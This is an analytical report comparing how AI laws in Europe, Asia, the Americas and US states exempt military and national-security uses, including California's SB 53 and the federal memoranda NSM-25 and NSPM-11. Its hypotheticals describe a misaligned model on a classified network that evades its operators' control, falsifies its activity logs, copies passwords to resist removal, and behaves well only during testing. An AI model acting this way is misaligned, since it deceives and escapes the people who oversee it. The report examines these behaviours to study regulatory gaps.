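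Autonomous weapons and nuclear command are matters of national defence, so the Convention has no rule on either. A misaligned model inside an intelligence agency's classified network would normally fall under the exemption in Article 3(2). Article 3(3) also exempts research on systems not yet available for use, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law, so it would usually cover the agency's work while it was still developing the model.

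### A treaty not yet in force

The Convention opened for signature in Vilnius on 5 September 2024, when ten parties, including the EU, the United States and the United Kingdom, signed it. Overheid.nl's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, a page in the Dutch government's treaty database, lists 21 signatories as of October 2026: the EU, fifteen of the Council of Europe's members, and Canada, Israel, Japan, the United States and Uruguay. Albania was the latest to sign, in June 2026.

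Only the EU has ratified the treaty, on 15 May 2026 at a meeting of ministers in Chișinău (Council of Europe, 2026). The treaty needs five ratifications, at least three of them from Council of Europe member states, according to *Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (2026), an article in the Hungarian business newspaper Portfolio. The EU is not a member state, so the treaty still needs four more ratifications, including at least three from member states.

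Portfolio draws on the international lawyer Mujib Jimoh, who calls the Convention "expressive hard law", meaning that it is binding in form but so far works mainly as a signal. Governments gain a reputation for supporting AI rules by signing, but ratifying can require a parliamentary vote and new legislation. Once the treaty is in force, a conference of the parties would interpret it and monitor how governments carry it out. The conference would not be a court and could not impose sanctions, but over time it could develop shared expectations of what AI rules based on human rights and the rule of law require.

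Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, states that have signed a treaty but not yet ratified it must not defeat its object and purpose. A government could hardly breach that duty through its use of military AI, because the Framework Convention excludes defence. Military AI from the EU's arms suppliers remains exempt even after ratification, because the EU undertakes, in a declaration reproduced by Overheid.nl, to apply the Convention to private companies through the AI Act, which has its own military exemption.

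The treaty also has few signatories outside Europe. Schwab and colleagues note that five of the eleven non-member states that negotiated it were Latin American, and that none came from Africa or from South, Southeast or continental East Asia. Of the five Latin American states, only Uruguay has signed. Neither Brazil nor South Korea has signed, so any AI rules for their security services have to come from national law.

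### Four national texts

South Korea's AI Basic Act has the closest counterpart to the EU's exemption. The Act and its enforcement decree took effect on 22 January 2026, according to the International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act*. The Future of Privacy Forum's *South Korea’s New AI Framework Act* explains that the Act does not apply to AI used solely for national defence and security. Under Article 4, a presidential decree specifies which AI qualifies. This is clearer than leaving each agency to judge for itself, but it lets the executive widen or narrow the exemption without a National Assembly vote.

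Because the exemption requires sole use, a company that sells one model to both hospitals and the army must still meet its civilian duties. The most relevant duty is in Article 32, "Obligation to ensure AI safety" (translated by the Korea Legislation Research Institute, 2026), which requires companies to identify and reduce risks in systems trained above a computing threshold. A model that a contractor builds only for the armed forces can be exempt from this duty.

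Removing the exemption would not automatically subject a targeting model to the Act's special duties for "high-impact AI". CSET's *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust* (2025), a translation by an American research centre, lists the uses that qualify, including energy supply, medical devices, the safe operation of nuclear facilities, loan decisions and the analysis of faces or fingerprints in criminal investigations. Weapons and intelligence analysis are not on the list, although the government can add further areas by decree. APC (2025), a network of digital-rights groups, calls the exemption controversial, but also criticises the Act for banning no AI systems and setting weak penalties.

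The government's plans to promote AI do include defence. Article 6 of the Act provides for AI master plans, and the plan for 2026 to 2028, 국가인공지능전략위원회's *대한민국 인공지능행동계획* (2026), lists AI-based defence among twelve strategic fields. The Korean state therefore coordinates its investment in military and civilian AI, although it separates the two when imposing safety duties.

Brazil's bill, number 2338 of 2023, has a narrower exemption. The version that the Senate approved in December 2024 exempts systems developed and used exclusively for national defence, and does not mention national security. An intelligence agency would therefore find it hard to claim the exemption for monitoring Brazilian citizens. The bill also prohibits autonomous weapon systems, but because the exemption applies to the whole bill, the prohibition would not cover a weapon built and used only by the armed forces. It would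 mainly affect police forces and private users.

Brazil's AI bill does not say who decides whether a system serves only defence, and it imposes no other duties in place of those it lifts. The country's 2018 data protection law also exempts defence and state security, but it requires separate legislation for them that allows only proportionate and strictly necessary measures. This requirement protects nobody until legislators pass that separate law, and they still had not done so when the Senate voted on the AI bill six years later.

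Canada's Artificial Intelligence and Data Act would have exempted AI according to who controlled it. The government introduced the act in 2022 as part of Bill C-27, which lapsed when Parliament was prorogued in January 2025. Section 3 would have exempted any product, service or activity under the direction or control of the Minister of National Defence, the director of the Canadian Security Intelligence Service, or the chief of the Communications Security Establishment, which intercepts foreign communications. The cabinet could have added the heads of other federal or provincial agencies by regulation.

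A separate subsection already exempted federal government institutions, including civilian ones, so the clause on defence and intelligence mattered mainly for contractors. A company that ran a surveillance system on the minister's instructions would have been exempt, whatever the system was for, but one that sold the ministry an ordinary commercial model would still have had a developer's duties, because the minister did not control how it built the model.

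An actor test like this is easier to apply than a purpose test, since a regulator can usually find out who controls a system. But it exempts a defence ministry's recruitment software, which a purpose test like the EU's would not.

Canada has an older law that partly fills the gap. Since 2019, the independent National Security and Intelligence Review Agency has had statutory power to review national-security activities across the federal government and to see most classified material. It can examine whether an intelligence service's use of AI is lawful and reasonable, but its recommendations do not bind the government. Its existence weakens the argument that secrecy makes outside inspection impossible.

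Japan's AI law, the AI Promotion Act of 2025, has no military exemption because it imposes very few obligations. It sets up a government plan for AI research and use, calls for companies to cooperate with it, and contains no fines. It also describes AI as important for national security. The defence ministry issued its own guidelines in June 2025, under which it classifies projects for AI-equipped weapons and other equipment by risk and reviews the riskier ones on legal and technical grounds. These guidelines are defence policy, so the ministry can change them.

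| Text | Status | Purpose or actor? | Exclusive use only? | Who decides? | Substitute duty in the text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea, AI Basic Act | In force since January 2026 | Purpose: defence or national security | Yes | The executive, by presidential decree | None |
| Brazil, Bill 2338/2023 (Senate version) | Bill | Purpose: national defence | Yes | Not specified | None |
| Canada, Artificial Intelligence and Data Act | Lapsed in January 2025 | Actor: who directs or controls the activity | No | The bill named three officials; the cabinet could add others | None |
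| Japan, AI Promotion Act | In force since 2025 | No exemption | Not applicable | Not applicable | Not applicable |

None of the three exemptions has even the general condition that the Framework Convention attaches to its own exemption for national security. Canada and Japan have signed the Convention, but ratifying it would not require them to regulate their armed forces' AI.

### China

China's main public rules on generative AI do not cover the internal systems of the armed forces. The Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since August 2023, apply to services offered to the public in mainland China. Article 2 excludes organisations that develop or use the technology without offering it to that public. The article does not mention the military, but an army that runs a language model on its own network is exempt because it does not offer the model to the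 public. A company that also offers the model to the public must follow the rules for the public version, but many of those rules concern the content that users see.

Two broader Chinese laws explicitly address the military. The Cybersecurity Law leaves the rules for protecting military networks to the Central Military Commission, which commands the armed forces, and the Data Security Law of 2021 does the same for military data. The commission seldom publishes its regulations in full, so outsiders cannot tell whether it requires targeting models to be tested before use or forbids some uses altogether.

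China's most prominent public text on military AI is a position paper it submitted to the United Nations in December 2021, which called on states to keep weapons under human control and to be prudent in using AI for military purposes. China uses such diplomatic papers to tell other governments what it wants them to believe or accept, and they contain no orders for Chinese officers.

This uncertainty matters for the argument that Western armies must move fast because their rivals work with few restrictions. The public record shows that China's civilian AI rules, like European and Korean ones, do not cover the armed forces, but not whether the Chinese military's internal rules are loose or strict. American officials may know more from intelligence, but a legislature that hasn't seen that evidence can only accept the argument on trust.

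### Why unpublished rules limit the comparison

The same difficulty affects countries that publish far more than China. Schwab and colleagues examined rules on general-purpose AI in twenty jurisdictions that host no developer of the most advanced models, including Brazil, Canada, Japan, South Korea and the EU. They found that exemptions like the EU's recur across the sample. They left defence and national security out of their count, although they had used defence as one of six measures of how widely the jurisdictions differed.

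Schwab and colleagues had a good reason to limit their study to civilian law. The study treats the absence of a rule as a finding, so five researchers spent June and July 2026 searching official gazettes, statute databases and ministry websites. They recorded an absence only after completing the search, and checked their results for each jurisdiction with an outside expert. This method works for civilian law because a state has to publish a duty before it can fairly punish a company for breaching it. A defence ministry, however, can bind its own officials through an unpublished directive. Schwab and colleagues point out that someone searching the public record cannot tell whether such a directive exists, so any count of defence rules would be systematically incomplete.

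The table above has the same limit. "None" in its last column means that the statute or bill imposes no substitute duty, but a ministry's internal orders may still impose one. Two countries could have identical exemptions, yet one could require months of tests on a targeting model under a secret directive while the other requires nothing. Comparisons also favour governments that publish their rules. Japan's guidelines make its defence ministry look better regulated than one that keeps similar guidelines secret, even if the second ministry enforces them more strictly.

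A government could disclose that a testing rule exists, which office enforces it and how many systems failed. This would reduce the uncertainty about its military rules without revealing anything useful to an enemy.

The civilian findings also show that the exemptions sometimes remove little protection. Only 22% of the provisions that Schwab and colleagues recorded are in binding law, and outside the EU none of the jurisdictions legally requires companies to evaluate the models they develop. If the Canadian or Brazilian army installs a misaligned general-purpose model in a classified system, the law will not have required the developer to evaluate it, but the same is true of a model installed in one of the country's hospitals. Most of the strongest models come from American and Chinese companies, so a legal duty to test them before any army installs them would be easiest to enforce in those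 two countries.

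## American state laws on frontier AI and the activities of the federal government

Congress has passed no general law on the companies that train the most powerful AI models, but three American states have. California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect on 1 January 2027. None has an article exempting the armed forces. They leave out most military use because their duties fall only on companies and their definitions of the danger that companies must manage exclude the federal government's lawful activities.

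### Thresholds and definitions in SB 53

SB 53 applies to frontier developers, meaning anyone who trains a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 computing operations. The count includes any later retraining, so a version that a company adapts for the army is still a frontier model. Most of the duties fall on large frontier developers, which, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

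The definition of a frontier model in California's SB 53 already leaves out much military AI. It covers only models trained on broad data and adaptable to many tasks. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection notes in its analysis of the bill that autonomous weapons typically use narrow AI built for the purpose. Software that only recognises tanks, for example, would not come under the law, whoever trained it.

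The central term is "catastrophic risk". In the text reproduced by AGORA, it means a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's work on a frontier model, or its storage, use or release of one, will contribute materially to a disaster. The disaster must kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or destroy more than $1 billion of property, in a single incident. The model must also do one of the following:

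1. give expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
2. carry out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human committed it, without meaningful human oversight;
3. evade the control of its developer or user.

SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk excludes risks from information that is publicly available elsewhere, from other software if the model did not materially contribute to the harm, and from "lawful activity of the federal government". This last exclusion affects most of the law's duties, because they refer to catastrophic risk.

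Under another clause near the end of SB 53, the act does not apply where it "strictly conflicts with the terms of a contract" between a frontier developer and a federal body. The clause is not limited to defence or classified work. Valid federal law already overrides state law, and SB 53 restates that rule separately, but this clause also allows contract terms agreed by a procurement officer and a company to override the act. If those terms forbid the company to tell outsiders about faults in its model, the state cannot require a report. The word "strictly" limits the exemption, because a company that can satisfy both the contract and the statute, for example by leaving out a secret detail, must still do so.

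### Which catastrophes fit the definition

The federal exception matters most for nuclear weapons. The wording about help in "releasing" a weapon fits a model that helps officers plan a nuclear strike, though the legislators were presumably thinking of terrorists. A strike that the president lawfully orders is federal activity, so the developer need not assess its model's role in one. An early-warning model that mistakes an exercise for an attack would probably fall outside the definition even without the exception, since it gives no expert help in releasing a weapon.

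Autonomous weapons would mostly not be covered even without the exception. A soldier who lawfully kills an enemy in war does not commit murder, and a soldier who hits the wrong building by mistake usually doesn't either. A weapon that did the same would therefore not meet the second condition, even if it killed hundreds of people unsupervised.

Mass surveillance, lawful or not, also falls outside the definition, which counts only deaths, serious injuries and property damage. A leader who used AI to seize power could not rely on the exception, because a coup is unlawful. But if officials loyal to the leader directed the system, it would be acting under human oversight, so the second condition would again not be met.

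A misaligned model inside a classified network fits the definition best, because the definition covers models that evade their user's control, and here the user is the government. Whether the exception applies is debatable. A company could argue that the risk arises from the government's lawful decision to run the model on its network. California could reply that a model that escapes its operators is not carrying out a government activity. California's reading is closer to the text and suits the law's purpose, since the civilian version would have the same tendency to evade control.

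The exception is also limited to the American federal government. If the same company supplies the British army, or the California National Guard while it serves under the governor, it has to count the risks of that force's lawful operations when those risks otherwise meet the definition.

### From SB 1047 to the Illinois act

California's first attempt, SB 1047, went further, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. It would have covered models trained with the same amount of computing at a cost of more than $100 million and required safety protocols before training began, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. A state Board of Frontier Models would have issued guidance and set auditing standards. The bill aimed to prevent "critical harm", and its exclusions from that term did not mention federal activity. It put no duties on the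 armed forces, but they would have benefited from its precautions, because developers would have had to take them before anyone knew which customers would use the model.

SB 53, by the same senator, Scott Wiener, at first had no federal exception either. Legislators added one in September 2025, in amendments that the committee says were meant "to address opposition concerns". The same amendments dropped independent audits, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and removed contractors from the whistleblower protections. The committee does not explain the federal exception separately. Legislators may have wanted to reassure companies with defence contracts, or to avoid a constitutional dispute with Washington.

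New York then adopted California's wording. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and an amendment replacing its text in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The first version had its own definition of critical harm, with a threshold of 100 deaths or $1 billion in damages, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). The amended text, in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, uses California's definition, including the exception for lawful federal activity.

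Illinois followed with its own law, adopted on 6 July 2026 according to Digital Policy Alert's *Cybersecurity regulation in Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB0315)*. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls the three states' definitions of catastrophic risk virtually identical. The laws differ more in what they require of companies.

| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act as amended | Illinois, SB 315 |
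|---|---|---|---|
| Exception for lawful federal activity | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Clause that yields to federal contracts | Yes | None in its sections on scope and exceptions | None |
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Yearly independent audit | No | No | From January 2028 |
| Whistleblower section | Yes | No | Yes |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

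The audit in Illinois is the most important difference. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the auditor may see unredacted versions of everything the company publishes, and reports on whether the company has substantially complied with the law's safety and transparency requirements. To protect national security, the company may restrict note-taking or require the auditor to read documents on its premises. This is a practical way to inspect sensitive work without publishing it. However, Illinois cannot grant security clearances, so an auditor without one could not read the classified parts of the file.

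New York and Illinois also define a "person", and therefore a developer, as an individual or a nongovernmental organisation, so a federal laboratory that trained its own frontier model would have no duties under either law. SB 53 does not define "person".

### What the Constitution prevents states from doing

No state could close the whole gap by removing the federal exception. The Constitution makes federal law supreme, and the Supreme Court has inferred from this that a state may not regulate the federal government directly or discriminate against it, a rule known as intergovernmental immunity. The rule goes back to *McCulloch v. Maryland* (1819), in which the Court struck down a state tax on a federal bank. In *Johnson v. Maryland* (1920), the Court held that the state could not punish a post office employee for driving a mail truck without a state licence. Under the same rule, California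 could not require the Department of War to test a model before using it, or send its own inspectors into a classified network.

A company that sells to the government has less protection. North Dakota required suppliers of alcohol to label bottles bound for military bases and to file monthly reports on their shipments. The federal government objected that the rules would raise its costs, but the Supreme Court upheld them five to four in *North Dakota v. United States* (1990), because they regulated the suppliers and did not discriminate against the government.

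States lose in court when they try to control the federal government's choice of supplier or single out its contractors. In *Leslie Miller v. Arkansas* (1956), the Supreme Court held that Arkansas could not require a state licence from a company building an air force base, because the state would then be reviewing the federal government's judgment that the company was fit for the job. In *United States v. Washington* (2022), the Court unanimously struck down a state law that made it easier to claim workers' compensation only for people employed by federal contractors at a particular nuclear site.

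SB 53 resembles the North Dakota rules in that it applies regardless of who the customer is and mostly requires developers to provide information. California could therefore probably delete the federal exception and require developers to assess how their models would behave in military use before delivering them. It could not forbid a delivery because of what the assessment found, or control what the armed forces did with the model afterwards, when several of the worst outcomes would occur.

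The registration rules in New York and Illinois are more open to challenge. From 2027, a large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in either state unless it files a disclosure statement and pays a fee. If a state used this rule to stop work on a defence contract, the developer could compare it to the Arkansas licence. The comparison is imperfect, because the statement lists names, addresses, owners and contacts, and the state does not judge the developer's competence.

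Defenders of the exception have a reasonable case. A state emergency office has no expertise in military operations, and a constitutional fight over defence contracts could delay the rest of the law. The federal government is already hostile to state AI laws. In December 2025, President Trump issued an order that suggested several ways to attack them, including action by the Federal Trade Commission. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) warns that both SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act could conflict with such federal efforts. A narrower exception would have met these concerns by leaving the government's operations alone, while making clear that developers must still assess a model's own tendency to escape control.

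### A model on a classified network

Suppose a large frontier developer in San Francisco sells a model to the public. The developer then retrains a version for the Department of War that no longer refuses questions about weapons, and the department runs this version on a classified network.

SB 53 requires the company to publish and follow a safety framework that explains how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks. The framework must cover all the company's frontier models, including the military one. If the company promises in the framework to test for loss of control before every release, it must also test the military version, unless this strictly conflicts with the contract. But the company writes the framework, so it can promise less for government versions if it publishes the change and a justification within 30 days.

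The company remains responsible for some risks of the military version even if the department's own use is exempt. For example, thieves might copy the model from the company's servers and use it to make a chemical weapon. Their actions would not be lawful federal activity, and the definition of catastrophic risk expressly includes the storage of a model. This risk is greater for a version trained to answer questions about weapons than for the public version.

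The company must also publish a transparency report when it deploys a new or substantially modified model. Handing the model to the department counts as deployment, unless it is for a trial mainly to evaluate the model. The report lists the model's intended uses and any general restrictions on them, and summarises the company's risk assessments. The company may redact what it must to protect national security, but it has to describe the redactions as far as secrecy permits. If the existence of the contract is classified, the company may have to publish nothing.

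Incident reports are where the law loses most of its force. A developer must report four kinds of "critical safety incident" to California's Office of Emergency Services:

- theft of, tampering with or other unauthorised access to the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) that results in death or injury;
- harm from a catastrophic risk;
- loss of control that causes death or injury;
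- deception by a model to defeat its developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke it, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

Only the second and fourth depend on the term "catastrophic risk", and therefore on the federal exception. So if the military version escapes control and someone dies, the company has to report it within 15 days of discovering it, even though the government was using the model. But the company may never discover it, because the department controls the network and SB 53 does not require a customer to tell the developer anything. Federal secrecy law would also prevent the company from giving classified details to state officials without clearance. The company could report the date and the fact that an incident occurred only if these were not secret.

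The category on deception has a different gap because it covers only deception aimed at the developer's controls. Suppose the model deceives its user by altering its activity logs so that the department's security staff do not notice it copying passwords. If nobody is hurt, the company would have no duty to report this, although it would be a clear early warning of a misaligned model. The duty could apply if the company did its own monitoring and the model deceived that monitoring.

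If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the company must disclose it within 24 hours to an appropriate authority with jurisdiction. This need not be a state authority, so the company could comply without breaching secrecy by alerting federal investigators with security clearance. Other incidents could also be reported federally, because California may accept compliance with federal reporting rules that are at least substantially equivalent to its own, even if those rules don't require any reports to California. Congress or a federal agency could therefore create a classified reporting channel that satisfied the state law.

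The rules on internal use in California's law hardly apply to the Defense Department. Large developers must send the state a summary, normally every three months, of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of frontier models. This covers a company engineer who uses such a model to write code in San Francisco, but not a Pentagon analyst, who is a customer. The statute does not specify whether use counts as internal when company staff operate the model for the department on its premises.

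The whistleblower protections still apply when a company's employees do defence work, but they cover only staff responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. The company may not punish these employees for reporting a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the law. The first ground does not protect an employee who objects only to a lawful military use, because the whistleblower section repeats the federal exception, but an employee can rely on the second to report that the company skipped a test promised in its framework.

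Such an employee may go to the state attorney general, a federal authority or a manager with the power to investigate. Only the federal and internal routes are realistic for classified information, because a state statute cannot authorise anyone to give it to a state official. Another federal statute protects employees of defence contractors who tell Congress or an inspector general about dangers to public safety, with exceptions for intelligence work. New York's act has no whistleblower section, so employees there depend on general labour law.

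In New York and Illinois, the company could not rely on a clause like California's that gives precedence to federal contracts, so it would have to show that federal law displaced the state duty. One precedent is *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), in which the Supreme Court shielded a maker of military helicopters from a state-law claim over a design the government had approved in reasonably precise terms. But that case was about compensation for a pilot's death, and a court might decide that a duty to report incidents interferes less with the government's choices.

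### What "lawful" leaves open

The exception applies only to lawful activity, but none of the three laws specifies which law the activity must comply with or who decides whether it does. A federal operation might comply with American statutes and still breach international humanitarian law. It might also rest on a legal opinion that the government keeps secret and a court later rejects.

The problem is worse because a developer assesses its model before delivery, when it cannot know every way the department will use it. The developer has to include unlawful federal activity only if the resulting risk is foreseeable and material. To include it, the developer's lawyers would in practice have to write that they expect an important customer to break the law. Few companies would do that without strong evidence, so most will probably treat all the government's planned uses as lawful.

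Only the state's attorney general can sue to enforce the penalties in California's frontier AI law. If a company left a military risk out of its assessment, the attorney general might have to prove that the federal activity creating the risk was unlawful. The company could try to move the case to federal court, and the federal government could invoke the state secrets privilege to withhold the evidence. Even if the attorney general won on every point, the company would pay at most $1 million per violation, and the judgment would not stop the federal activity.

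The federal exception removes less protection than it appears to, because SB 53 imposes only light duties. The law sets no particular safety standard and bans no use of AI. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) credits it with making developers legally accountable for their own commitments, but argues that "mere transparency is insufficient". Even without the exception, a company could supply a dangerous military model as long as it described the danger accurately and kept to its own framework.

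### Testing and legislation at the federal level

Unlike the states, the president and Congress have authority over the armed forces. So far they have used it mainly to involve security agencies in checking commercial models before release. Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, directed agencies to set up a voluntary scheme within 60 days. According to Mondaq, developers may give the government access to certain models for up to 30 days before release, down from 90 in an earlier draft. The order rules out mandatory licences or approval.

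Models qualify based on their cybersecurity performance in a classified benchmarking process, for which agencies including the National Security Agency and the Treasury are responsible. Outsiders cannot check a classified benchmark, and a developer that dislikes the results can release its model anyway. But the process shows that officials with clearance can test a company's model against secret standards, and they could test the version sold to the Department of War in the same way.

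The order does not require agencies to check whether the models they install are misaligned. Its instructions on the government's own systems concern defence against hackers. The Department of War and the committee responsible for national security systems must both give priority to protecting their networks. Following these instructions will better protect an agency against foreign intrusion. The order's counterpart for military and intelligence use, NSPM-11, followed a few days later and is meant to speed up adoption.

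The draft Great American AI Act, published on 4 June 2026 by the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, would put federal rules on frontier models into statute. Obernolte and Trahan argue that lasting rules need an act of Congress, not just an executive order. This argument applies at least as strongly to military use, where a president can change defence policy alone. But the proposal focuses on the companies that develop AI models, and a federal duty on developers would not by itself require the military to test what it buys.

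The draft could also reduce existing protection. For three years, Section 121 would override state laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models, while leaving in place general laws and laws on how people use or deploy AI. Much of SB 53, RAISE and SB 315 would probably count as regulation of development, including the duty to publish and follow a safety framework. Unless Congress replaced that duty with one at least as strong, the company in San Francisco could retrain its model for the Department of War without any statutory obligation to follow its own safety framework. The House Democratic caucus's commission on AI has declined to support the draft in its current form.

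## American rules for AI in intelligence and other national security systems

State legislatures cannot regulate the federal government's own use of AI, and Congress has left most of the rulemaking to the executive branch. Civilian agencies follow a memorandum from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the president's budget office. Presidential memoranda govern AI in national security systems, and President Trump replaced the main one in June 2026.

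### The budget office's exemption

The budget office's director set the civilian rules in M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025). The rules require agencies to follow minimum risk-management practices for "high-impact" AI, meaning AI that could have significant effects. An agency must have a plan to suspend such a system if it performs badly, and must stop using it if the risks can't be properly mitigated. Agencies must also list their uses of AI every year.

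One sentence in the appendix exempts AI that serves as a component of a national security system. The exemption depends on the system, not the department that owns it. For example, if two offices of the Department of Homeland Security used the same language model, M-25-21 would cover its use to screen applications for disaster aid but not its use on a classified network to look for terrorists. Other civilian agencies also own or operate national security systems, according to the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-12*, a policy on protecting such systems from hackers. Conversely, M-25-21 covers the Department of War's unclassified personnel software.

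Related documents contain broader exemptions. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2026) tells agencies to leave out of their yearly lists any AI used within the intelligence community or in national security systems. An intelligence agency's tool for sorting job applications therefore stays off the list even if it isn't used for intelligence work. The companion memorandum on buying AI, M-25-22, also exempts acquisitions related to national security, as JD Supra's *White House Unveils Updated AI Guidelines for Federal Agencies* notes.

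### The 2024 memorandum and its framework

President Biden's 2023 order on AI left most national-security work to a separate memorandum. The White House issued it in October 2024 as the *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (NSM-25). It required agencies to appoint chief AI officers, set up governance boards and follow a more detailed framework.

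That document, the White House's *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security* (2024), prohibited nine uses of AI. Agencies could not use AI to track people solely because they exercised constitutional rights, to infer someone's religion or politics from biometric data alone, or to make the final decision on an asylum claim. They also could not use it to estimate civilian casualties before a strike without rigorous testing and trained supervision. Another prohibition concerned nuclear weapons.

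Under the framework, an agency could not circulate an intelligence report based solely on AI output unless it gave readers sufficient warning of that fact. Using AI as the sole means of producing finished analysis was also presumed to be high-impact, which triggered a list of minimum practices. Both rules applied only when AI did all the work, so an analyst who skimmed a model's draft, changed a sentence and signed it could argue that neither applied, even though a busy person trusting a fluent summary is probably the more likely mistake. The general definition of high impact might still have covered that case, because it included AI output that formed a principal basis for a decision with significant risks to national security.

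Before a high-impact use, an agency had to assess the benefits and risks in writing, test the system in realistic conditions and train its operators, including in how to avoid relying on it too much. Where practical, someone who had not helped develop the system had to evaluate it. The agency was not supposed to use the system if the benefits did not meaningfully outweigh the remaining risks.

Chief AI officers could waive one of these practices for a specific application for up to a year at a time. They had to find in writing that following the practice would increase risks to privacy, civil liberties or safety, would unacceptably impede critical operations, or would cause exceptionally grave damage to national security. They then had three days to tell the department's head and the president's national security adviser. Departments had to publish the number of waivers every year. Chief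 AI officers could not waive the nine prohibitions.

It is hard to judge how well this worked. The minimum practices were due on 22 April 2025, three months after President Trump took office. A footnote in Vought's memorandum of that month gives examples of the policies that govern national security systems but does not name the framework, which was still formally in force. Because outsiders know little about what agencies did, much of the argument over the framework's repeal is about what its text required.

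### NSPM-11

President Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 on 5 June 2026. It rescinds NSM-25 "and associated guidance", which on an ordinary reading includes the framework. The White House groups its own policy under four pillars:

- Adoption: agencies must make the most advanced models broadly available to national-security staff without delay, and remove unnecessary barriers to using them.
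- Adaptation: agencies adapt commercial or open-source AI for their missions, and may customise or build their own where commercial products are unsuitable.
- Assurance: AI must be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, and agencies must test it. This pillar also prevents suppliers from disabling or changing a system on which forces depend.
- Accountability: agencies may not use AI for censorship, ideological bias or unlawful surveillance, and commanders and agency heads answer for compliance.

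Two terms under assurance matter for the risk of a misaligned model. Steerability is the ability to shape a system's "internal behavior" so that it pursues a given set of objectives. Controllability is the ability to monitor and correct what a system does. A model that sorts reports on a classified network might also copy passwords to make itself harder for administrators to remove. It would not be steerable, because it pursues an objective nobody gave it, and it would not be controllable if staff could neither notice nor stop the copying.

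NSPM-11 therefore covers misalignment, at least in principle. NSM-25 did too, since it defined AI safety to include the "unintended behavior of AI models". But NSPM-11's public text sets no threshold for steerability and does not specify who decides whether a model is steerable enough. A model could also appear steerable by behaving well only during testing. The memorandum defines "AI incident response" in terms of degraded performance and lost or leaked data, so a model that did its job perfectly while quietly altering records might not count as an incident. The public text never uses "AI incident response" after defining it, though the classified annex might.

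### Documents due by October 2026

NSPM-11 leaves most of the detail to other documents. It required the budget office's director and the Committee on National Security Systems, an interagency body, to issue a policy on governing AI in these systems by 3 September 2026, 90 days after the signing. The policy must include reporting requirements and resemble the civilian rules in M-25-21 as far as appropriate. If its drafters follow that instruction closely, something like the minimum practices of 2024 could return. Neither the director nor the committee appears to have published the policy by early October.

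The classified annex was due on the same day. NSM-25 also had a classified annex, but a long public framework accompanied it in 2024.

The National Security Agency, the Secretary of War and the Director of National Intelligence had until 3 October, 120 days after the signing, to submit standard testing methods to two White House officials for review. The methods were to be published afterwards only "where appropriate", so the agencies could have met the deadline without anyone outside government knowing. A joint strategy for AI risk management, with baseline security practices, was due for review on the same date. The memorandum also plans a test range for national-security AI, if Congress provides the money.

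Companies may see the new standards before the public does. Crowell & Moring expects the four pillars to become requirements in government contracts (*National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI*, 2026). A contract could require a supplier to prove that its model is steerable, which a general policy cannot do by itself.

### What changed between the two memoranda

| | NSM-25 and its framework (2024) | NSPM-11 (2026) |
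|---|---|---|
| Prohibited uses | Nine specific uses | Censorship, ideological bias and unlawful surveillance |
| Safeguards for risky uses | Minimum practices for high-impact AI | None listed; the governance policy may add some |
| Testing | Realistic tests, with independent evaluation where practicable | Testing required in general terms; standard methods and a test range planned |
| Waivers of safeguards | Up to a year, renewable; number published yearly | No rule in the public text |
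| Records of AI use | Yearly inventory of high-impact uses for the national security adviser | Left to the governance policy |
| Staff who report problems | Agencies had to update whistleblower protections | Not mentioned |
| International law | Named humanitarian and human-rights law | Refers only to "applicable laws" |
| Responsibility | Human chain of command | Human chain of command |
| Rights enforceable in court | None | None |

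A person whom an agency tracked for attending a protest could not have enforced the 2024 prohibition in court. She would have had to rely on the Constitution or a statute, as she would today. Losing the prohibition matters more inside government. In 2024, an official could cite it to tell a superior that a planned use was forbidden. Under NSPM-11's public text, the same official would usually have to argue that the use was unlawful, which is harder to establish and may prompt the superior to seek a second opinion from the agency's lawyers.

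### Speed and the chain of command

The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) presents NSPM-11 as a way to meet "surging demand" for AI while keeping clear lines of accountability. DiMolfetta (2026), in *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI*, reported that the order also seeks closer partnerships with AI companies and gives instructions to guard their models and data centres against foreign adversaries.

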